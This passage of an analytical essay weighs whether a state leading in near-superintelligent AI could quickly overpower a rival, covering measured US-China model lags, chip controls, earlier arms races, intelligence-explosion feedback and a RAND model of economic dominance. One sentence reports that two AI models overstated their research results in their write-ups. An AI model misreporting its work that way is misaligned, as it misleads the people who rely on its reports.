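Supporters of the scenario can answer that all these examples come from wars between opponents of similar intelligence. Ukrainian engineers can work out how to jam a Russian drone partly because its designers think much as they do. In the Marine Corps University Press article *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI that exceeds human ability to bring "immediate and total disruption to strategic thought". In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall calls AGI a "sweeping invalidation" of most assumptions military strategists rely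 on. Weisiger and Stokes also write mainly about AGI, which is by definition less capable than a near-superintelligent system.

The sceptics' case is weakest where it relies on human speed or human patience. A counter-innovation helps only if the defender understands the new weapon and responds before the next version appears. If the leader's AI could rewrite its hacking tools every day and the rival needed a month to respond, the rival would always be defending against an old version. In Afghanistan and Iraq, the deaths of American soldiers wore down support for the occupation, but machines could take over some of the dangerous work. The history of cyberattacks also mostly reflects what human hackers have managed.

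How much extra intelligence helps depends on the contest. A good chess program beats every human, but even a perfect player cannot beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. War contains contests of both kinds. Finding flaws in software is probably closer to chess. Crossing a minefield under artillery fire depends much more on how many vehicles and shells each side has, and even the best route through would mean heavy losses for an attacker of any intelligence. Replying that a superintelligence would find some way round this only restates the disagreement. An essay in Small Wars Journal calls the effects of superintelligence "beyond any present ability to model". If so, a government planning to corner its rival has no good grounds for expecting a quick victory, though nobody can rule one out.

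Arbel and Tokson nearly concede that a lead in superintelligence could be decisive. They write that its strategic advantages could be enormous and that it might produce ideas humans could neither conceive of nor counter. They object that deploying such a system before anyone knew how to align it with human goals would be extraordinarily reckless. That is a good reason for a government not to deploy one, but it leaves open what would happen if a government did so and stayed in control.

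The appeal to superior intelligence also tends to overlook the rival's own AI. A rival a few months behind would have powerful AI working on its defence, and the leader's AI would have to outthink that system as well as the rival's generals. Past wars are a poor guide only if the gap between the two systems is very large, so the argument works only if its supporters can show that the leader would get and keep a large enough lead.

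## How far the second mover is behind, and how it catches up

On published tests, the best Chinese AI models are roughly three to ten months behind the best American ones, depending on the test and how the lag is calculated. Many estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. China's lag on a given test is at most the gap between the two, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and Chinese companies may have better models that they have not published.

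### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

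The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. It then grew by a day every day, because no better open model appeared. But Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since October 23, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and on that date the lag was 52 days. The earlier date is better for assessing a contest between states, since a Chinese agency would not have to wait for the public download.

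Raschka's method tends to make the lag look short. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. An analyst can measure the lag from the release of either one, and the choice biases the result, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Raschka uses the higher-scoring model, which came out later and therefore gives a shorter lag.

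The research group Epoch AI compared models' hacking ability using a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That put it six to seven months behind OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

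The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests and gets a similar answer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June, and concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had "broadly held". Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as expecting open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

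Epoch AI's latest direct comparison of American and Chinese models covers both open and closed Chinese models, with data through December 2025. Every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI has only a comparison of open and closed models, in which open models trailed by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of three months for that lag, so it had not shrunk.

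The uncertainty about a single model's level can be as large as the lag. In Epoch AI's data, China's DeepSeek-V3.2 scores about 145, but its true level could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 147. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that six-point range equals about five months of progress. The average lag over three years is therefore more reliable than any claim about the lag in a particular week.

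### What the measurements miss

Followers trail by less on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of about 110 results on 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, and public questions also get into training data by accident. A state that wanted to break into a rival's power grid would face problems that nobody had published, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

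The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked much lower after Artificial Analysis changed its main index in late October 2026. It scored 55 on the old version, which Willison noted was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. The new version has more private questions and more long tasks that a model must complete by itself. Kimi fell from fourth place to twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American large models pulled ahead again?").

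The new test does not explain the whole drop. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) reported in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* that the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese model grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month. The American score rose seven points in that time, while the Chinese score rose one point.

A model can also be close to the frontier in general ability but far behind in hacking. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. Within a week, British and American government testers had examined Kimi K3's hacking ability. Shen's *China's Kimi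 K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that it scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, an ability that matters far more in this scenario than a general score.

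User preference ratings are an even worse guide to the size of the gap. The Next Web (2026) reported that in March the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464 on Arena, where users compare two answers and choose the one they prefer. On the scale such ratings normally use, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time, though The Next Web described it as a lead of less than three percentage points. Users are mostly judging chatbot answers, and models that differ little in those could still differ greatly in difficult technical work.

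These estimates exclude unreleased models, a limitation Raschka mentions. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners 13 days before releasing it to the public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a similarly capable open model arrived five months after that announcement. Anthropic must have had its model for some time before announcing it, so its lead over Z.ai, which made the open model, could have been longer than five months unless Z.ai held its own model back for just as long.

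Suppose the leader's best internal model is four months ahead of its public one, and the follower's is one month ahead. If the public models are three months apart, the internal ones are six months apart. If the leader released nothing, published tests would reveal very little about the lag.

A country's lag in military use may also be shorter or longer than its lag in models. An American company's model does not become a weapon until some part of the government gets access to it, moves it onto secure networks and trains people to use it. A Chinese agency can download GLM-5.3 and start the same work without asking anyone. If this work takes the leading country eight months and the follower three, a five-month lead in models disappears by the time both have something usable. It is equally possible that the follower takes longer and the lag grows, and tests of models cannot settle which is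 more likely.

The follower also needs enough chips to run its models. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). A government could give military users priority over paying customers and use other companies' chips, since anyone can run an open model. But a state that can run only a tenth as many copies of a model as its rival is at a serious disadvantage, even if each copy is just as capable.

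### How close the American laboratories are

The leading American companies are closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index with 169 points, and Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Three points is less than three months of progress at the usual pace. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it scored a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable. But when Epoch's staff graded the two models on tasks from their own work, Astra averaged 17 points less than Fable.

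Rival laboratories also make the same discoveries at almost the same time. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic then posted its own, and according to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers published simpler proofs within days.

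Mathematicians had tried to settle that question for decades, and two companies did so in the same month, presumably because their models had reached a similar level. This is good evidence that when one laboratory makes a breakthrough, another can often make it too, so a single American company is less likely to get six months ahead of every other. It is weaker evidence that Chinese laboratories can keep up, because Anthropic and OpenAI have comparable chips, recruit from the same pool of people and work in the same city.

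That matters if the leader in the scenario is a company. If the leader is the United States, a domestic rival is no obstacle, because the government could use both companies' models or order them to cooperate. Close competition might even help China, which would have several laboratories to learn from or steal from instead of one.

### How a follower catches up

Followers have usually caught up after each advance and then fallen behind again. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four early chatbot-era tests into a single score, on which the open model Llama 2 got 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7. Open models did not overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. By December, DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o, with 94.1 to its 95.5, but OpenAI had already released o1, which put the followers behind again.

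Independent discovery is harder to prevent than any other way of catching up. The follower needs only competent researchers, enough computing power to test their ideas, and some indication of which ideas are worth testing. Chinese laboratories have the researchers. Qi credits much of their progress in the past two years to their own improvements in algorithms, model design and efficiency, which let them come close to American models with far fewer chips.

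Published research helps the second mover catch up, and so does the mere news that something works, as happened with o1. The simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed the same pattern, because mathematicians who know that a proof exists can stop wondering whether to look for one. A leader can cut off this help only by hiding its results as well as its methods, which is difficult for a company whose income depends on telling customers how good its models are.

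Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, lets a follower acquire some of the leader's abilities without repeating all of the leader's work. It requires access to those outputs, so it can't be used on a model that its developer keeps secret. American companies are now trying to block distillation, and Qi expects this to make Chinese developers rely more on their own data, computing power and training methods. If distillation explains much of China's recent progress, the lag could grow quickly once the leader stopped selling access to its best system. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much it explains.

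Stealing a model's trained weights would cut the lag most suddenly, to almost nothing on the day of the theft. The lag would then grow again unless the thief could keep up or steal the next model. As Aschenbrenner warned, American laboratories could probably not stop a determined state from stealing weights, but the thief would still need chips to run them.

Hiring a competitor's researchers transfers knowledge that is in neither the weights nor the papers, such as which experiments failed. ByteDance, the Chinese company that made the second-placed model in The Next Web's comparison, recruited the senior Google researcher Wu Yonghui in 2025 to help lead its AI work. But new employees bring only what they knew when they left, and in this field that knowledge goes out of date within months. A government could also make such moves much rarer by requiring security clearances at its laboratories.

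### What chip controls do to the lag

The follower's biggest handicap is a shortage of computing power. A laboratory with less of it can run fewer experiments and train only smaller models. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

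Export controls are a large part of the reason, although some chips get past them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Chinese companies have also rented computing power in data centres abroad, which is not counted in China's 10 percent.

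The United States moved to close that second route in November 2026. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses remote access to these chips. A follower's measured lag grows every day until it releases a better model, so that delay alone could add months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the combined pressure on chips and distillation might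 put Chinese models at most nine months behind.

China's own factories are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

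Despite these very large differences, Chinese models have been only months behind. One explanation is that algorithms, copying and skilled engineering make up for most of the shortage, in which case the lag would stay near its present length. Another is that the shortage has not yet had its full effect, because today's models come from chips that companies bought or rented before the latest restrictions. The lag would then grow in 2027. The widening on Artificial Analysis's new index fits this second explanation better, although a few weeks of data could easily reflect only the timing of releases.

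### Three earlier races

Bostrom bases his view of how long such leads usually last on a table in *Superintelligence* that lists the years in which countries first had strategically important technologies. Three of its cases follow, with the month of each first successful test or launch.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
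| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |

The atomic bomb had the longest lag, even though Soviet spies had supplied the American design. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could still have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without that information, so the theft saved perhaps two or three years out of six or seven. Even with the design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. With satellites, both countries already had large rocket programmes, and the second country launched its own almost at once.

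The hydrogen bomb shows how much a lag depends on what counts as having the weapon. The Soviet test of 1953 got only part of its force from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb of the more powerful American type until November 1955, three years after the United States. But the American device of 1952 weighed more than 70 tons and no aircraft could have carried it, while the weaker Soviet one was small enough for a bomber. In 1953, a government could therefore have judged either country to be ahead.

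Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium, because they are hard to make and a stolen model is of limited use without them. But China already has many. It is in a better position than the Soviet Union was in 1945, when it had no plutonium, but a worse one than the United States was in 1957, when it had its own rockets.

### The lag today and near superintelligence

The evidence indicates that China's released models are roughly three to seven months behind those of the United States. In hacking, which matters most to the scenario, the lag is probably in the upper half of that range. Results on private tests suggest that the lag could be eight months or more for unfamiliar problems, and unreleased American models may lengthen it by an amount that nobody outside the laboratories can measure.

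A lag of this length neither confirms the scenario nor rules it out. It is about as long as the leads that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner thought might be enough, so the sceptics cannot dismiss the argument by saying that any lead would last only weeks. But the leader would have only a few months to build its tools and use them.

Today's lag also depends on companies selling their best models to almost anyone, researchers changing jobs freely and news of each advance travelling within hours. A government that believed it was close to superintelligence would probably end all of this. The follower could then no longer distil the leader's models or learn much from its announcements, and would have to rely on its own discoveries and its spies. Computing power would also matter more if AI systems were doing the research and needed chips to do it.

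Theft could instead shorten the lag. The closer a model came to superintelligence, the more a rival would be willing to risk to steal it. A successful theft in the last months before superintelligence would leave the leader with almost no lead in time, though it would probably still have far more chips. So the lag near superintelligence could be a year or a few weeks. The present figure of about half a year is a reasonable starting point, but it comes from a race in which the leader has mostly been selling its best work to the public.

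## Whether the gap would widen once AI does AI research

If the leader automates its AI research before the rival does, the leader speeds up while the rival continues at the old pace, so the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability.

### Six months at four times the speed

If the leader's AI takes over research and makes it four times as fast, a rival six months behind, still working at the human pace, needs another six months to reach the same point. In that time the leader makes as much progress as human researchers would make in 24 months. When the rival's AI takes over too, the rival is still six months behind in time, but the gap in progress has grown from six months of human research to 24.

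If the rival also gets a fourfold speed-up, the gap stops growing once it is four times its original size. Beyond that, it grows only if the leader's research continues to accelerate or the rival gains less from automation than the leader did.

The result is sensitive to when and how well the rival automates its AI research. In each case below, the leader works at four times the old pace from the start. The gaps are in months of progress at the old pace, and the lag is in calendar months.

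| The rival's research | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 24 | 42 | 10.5 |
| Doubles in speed in month 6 | 24 | 36 | 9 |
| Becomes four times as fast in month 6 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Is twice as fast from the start and four times as fast from month 3 | 12 | 12 | 3 |

The last case may be the most realistic. A rival six months behind has AI nearly as good as the leader's, and that AI would probably contribute to the rival's research before it could do all of it.

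The time it takes to turn a new model into working tools also reduces the gap that matters in a fight. If this takes both sides two months, the tools they use in month six come from the models of month four, when the gap in the fourfold case was 18 months.

On Epoch AI's index, 24 months of progress at the recent trend of 14 points a year is 28 points. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later, a difference of only 20 points. Nobody knows whether 28 points would be enough to overwhelm a rival's defences.

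A fourfold speed-up is also a lot to ask of automation. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and making them more productive does not give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

*labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45.*

With the same chips, four times as much labour makes progress only 2.1 times as fast. Making progress four times as fast takes about 12 times as much labour. By the same formula, a rival with equally productive researchers and a tenth of the leader's computing power would advance at about a third of the leader's pace, or more slowly, since AI researchers also need chips to run on. Chinese developers advance much faster than that today, presumably because they learn so much from the leaders.

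### Whether the speed-up would feed on itself

Most models of an intelligence explosion make the speed of improvement depend on how capable AI already is. Ord gives the usual equation as

*dA/dt = kA^r,*

where *A* is AI capability, *k* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly capability feeds back into research. If *r* is exactly 1, capability grows exponentially, and a fixed lag gives the leader a fixed ratio. For example, if capability doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead is always twice as capable. If *r* is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards equality although both sides keep improving. If *r* is above 1, the ratio grows, and in the equation capability becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, but the equation might still describe a long stretch of real growth.

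Tom Davidson and others at the research group Forethought have argued that *r* could be above 1 even if nobody built any more chips. In Ord's account of the argument, *A* is how efficiently AI uses computing power, so doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. Those researchers then find further efficiency gains. But researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and good ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on whether the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty. Ord points out that this is strictly an explosion of labour, since it produces more AI researchers but not necessarily cleverer ones.

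The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the growing difficulty of research usually outweighs the speedup from AI research. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. Chip-making supports his first point, since doubling the density of chips came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Forethought's equations also include this effect, so the disagreement is largely about its size.

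Thorstad's last argument depends on how one measures performance. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Those ratings are logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. In a contest between two hacking systems, the odds of winning may be the better measure, and that would favour the leader.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concedes another objection, that some improvements in algorithms help only when the training run is very large. He gives an example, with made-up numbers, of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and one 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Some apparent progress in algorithms would then come from having more chips, and it would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.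 He thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of training runs doesn't change much in that time. He is guessing about what companies do in private, and he asks them to publish the data.

Ord argues that each round of AI improvement, which he calls a generation, takes some minimum time. If so, capability cannot become infinite on any date, however much each round adds. He is replying to a scenario that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The minimum time varies with the kind of improvement. A better program for organising a model's work might take seconds to write, but better pretraining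 takes months and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. The quick kinds of improvement would probably run out soon, because they change so little of the system.

He therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortened the rounds, continue at a fast, steady exponential rate, and then level off near some ceiling. For two countries on the same path, the ratio between them would grow during the acceleration and hold steady during the exponential phase. It would shrink near the ceiling, because the leader would have little left to gain while the follower kept growing. A leader that waited for a larger advantage could therefore wait too long and see its advantage shrink.

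The length of a round matters especially when the lead is short. In a six-month lead, a leader that needs three months to design, train and test each new model completes two rounds, while one that needs two weeks completes 13. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report these times.

AI researchers have been divided for years on whether AI research done by AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median respondent gave a 41 to 60 percent chance that the argument for one is broadly correct, as in earlier surveys back to 2016. But the survey described a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A loop that took four years would fit that description but come too late for a state with a six-month lead.

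### A model of lasting economic dominance

A lead can also grow through the economy, without AI that improves itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, models two competing economies and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more widely its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap is how much more capacity it has to run AI. The model gives the leader an initial advantage in all three that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. After that, whether the follower catches up depends on how the gaps affect one another.

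Better technology leads to wider use, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology. Meanwhile the technology gap tends to close as knowledge spreads, and the deployment gap tends to close as the follower adopts AI too. If there is plenty of hardware and technology does not reinforce itself directly, the leader pulls away when

*(effect of technology on deployment) × (effect of deployment on technology) > (rate at which the technology gap closes) × (rate at which the deployment gap closes).*

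In Sytsma's example of a strong feedback loop, both effects are 0.9 and both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year. The product of the effects, 0.81, is far more than the product of the closing rates, 0.04, so the lead grows even though the leader's technology spreads quickly. In an example where AI progress stalls, the effects are 0.05 and 0.1 and both gaps close at a rate of 0.25 a year. The product of the effects is then 0.005 and the product of the closing rates is about 0.06, so the follower catches up.

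A hardware shortage can hold a leader back, because the leader cannot deploy AI without chips to run it. In one of Sytsma's examples, the products are 0.08 and about 0.02, which meets the condition for pulling away, but scarce hardware keeps the gap bounded. The shortage can also protect the leader. If the leader earns more from AI and spends enough of that money on data centres, it can keep adding capacity faster than the follower can afford to.

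Many quantities in the model are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, 500 for each combination of the four head starts with fast or slow investment. In about 21 percent, the two economies were converging. In another 28 percent, they were moving apart so slowly that the leader's income in year 20 averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. In the remaining 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

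The length of the head start made less difference than the debate about leads suggests. With fast investment, a three-month head start produced a 100-fold gap in 45.8 percent of runs, and a 24-month head start produced one in 62 percent. It mattered much more whether technology reinforced itself, as it did in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. In most of the other 82, the gap came from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

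These percentages depend on the inputs Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities that anyone will dominate the world economy. Sytsma let the feedback of technology on itself range from −0.3 to 0.5 a year, which made technology self-reinforcing by assumption in about five-eighths of the runs. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. Someone who thinks self-reinforcing technology is unlikely could use the same model and conclude that such dominance is rare.

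Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the growth of its hardware. In its strongest form, it prevented 93 percent of the 100-fold gaps in runs where technology did not reinforce itself, but only 12 percent in runs where it did. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented 19 percent and less than 1 percent, respectively. When strong denial began earlier, while the income gap was still small, it prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps in the self-reinforcing runs. The United States, which leads, now uses similar policies against China. In the model, however, the follower must use them against the leader, and China has much less control over America's supply of chips than America has over China's.

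These results concern only economic dominance. Sytsma says they do not show that a leader could force anyone to do anything, and he leaves open whether wealth on that scale would turn into military or political power. Such a lead would also come far too late for the short-window scenario. Even with self-reinforcing technology, the runs that reached a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to do so.

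### How little a lead grows in six months

Sytsma's highest rate of self-reinforcement is easy to reproduce, and it gives a rough idea of what might happen within a short window. He starts from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Davidson that better software has the same effect as doubling computing power every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. They think automating AI research might multiply that rate by three to six, and Sytsma takes four, so the extra growth is (4 − 1) × 1.4. He then assumes that only half of software progress matters for the overall quality of AI, and that only a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives as a lasting lead after the rival has copied what it can:

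*0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53 a year.*

He rounds this down to 0.5. If one ignores everything else in the model, the logarithm of the technology gap then grows by about 28 percent in six months, since e^(0.5 × 0.5) is about 1.28. A leader whose technology was twice as good as its rival's would have technology 2.4 times as good after six months, 6.6 times as good after two years, and more than 4,000 times as good after five years. The feedback can therefore make a lead overwhelming within a decade and still do very little for a leader that has to win within six months.

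This result depends heavily on the two fractions. Without them, the leader's software would double in efficiency four times in six months while the rival's doubled once, so the leader's advantage would grow eightfold. Studies of where AI progress comes from give some support for the half. The quarter is only an assumption about how much leaks, and a leader that had stopped selling access to its models and locked down its laboratories might keep much more. The leader's software advantage might therefore grow by as little as about a fifth or as much as eightfold in six months, depending mostly on secrecy.

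### What AI contributes to AI research now

In November 2026 Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. The evaluation organisation METR had spent months investigating the company's research with unusually deep access. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

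If research went twice as fast, a six-month lag would equal 12 months of progress at the old pace. But researchers disagree about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues for less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power, which also speeds up research. On his account, the acceleration depends partly on spending, and a leader could not sustain it for long without new data centres.

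The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that AI assistance may have had little to do with Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic adopted the same kind of training on a large scale a year after OpenAI did. Each company would then have sped up once, because of a new training method, with no feedback loop. A year or so of data from a single company is not enough to rule out this explanation.

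*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) more directly measured a narrower ability, that of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The AI model being tested only describes which experiments to run. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiments and reports the results. The test consists of eight new problems in AI research, and each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

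Each model's score measures how quickly it got results compared with the expert. A model scores 2 if it needs 20 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

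On that trend, a developer six months behind has AI that uses experimental computing power only a quarter as efficiently as the leader's. AI is quickly getting faster at reaching results that experts can also reach, but the quality of its final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. By that measure, a six-month lead makes the leader's results about a third better.

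The test also gives each model a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a newly invented component. The human experts did not invent anything either, so the lack of invention may reflect the problems as much as the models.

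Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, using Kokotajlo's assumptions. The chance that better research judgement alone would produce ever faster progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. In another model they tried, progress sustained itself across most of the plausible range if AI did all the research, but under much narrower conditions if a third of research spending still went to people.

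Two studies of more open-ended research found much weaker performance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method and still did not fully solve the task.

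The other study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These results fit together if AI is good at improving existing methods and poor at inventing new ones. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* makes a similar distinction between shallow and deep improvements. Its example of a deep improvement is Muon, a training algorithm that people invented in 2024, which cut the time needed to train a small test model by 21 percent. In January 2026 an AI system made a piece of chip software more than 15 percent faster than the best human version, but experts said its strategy resembled the one people already used. A rival's own AI could probably find shallow improvements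 like this a few months later. Deep ideas that the leader kept secret would be much harder to match, but so far there is little sign that AI produces such ideas in AI research.

Outsiders will soon have better evidence on whether the gap would widen. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to track how much of the company's research AI does and how the company divides up its computing power. A rival government can read these figures too. A leader that wanted to hide an approaching breakthrough would have to stop publishing them, and that might itself warn the rival.

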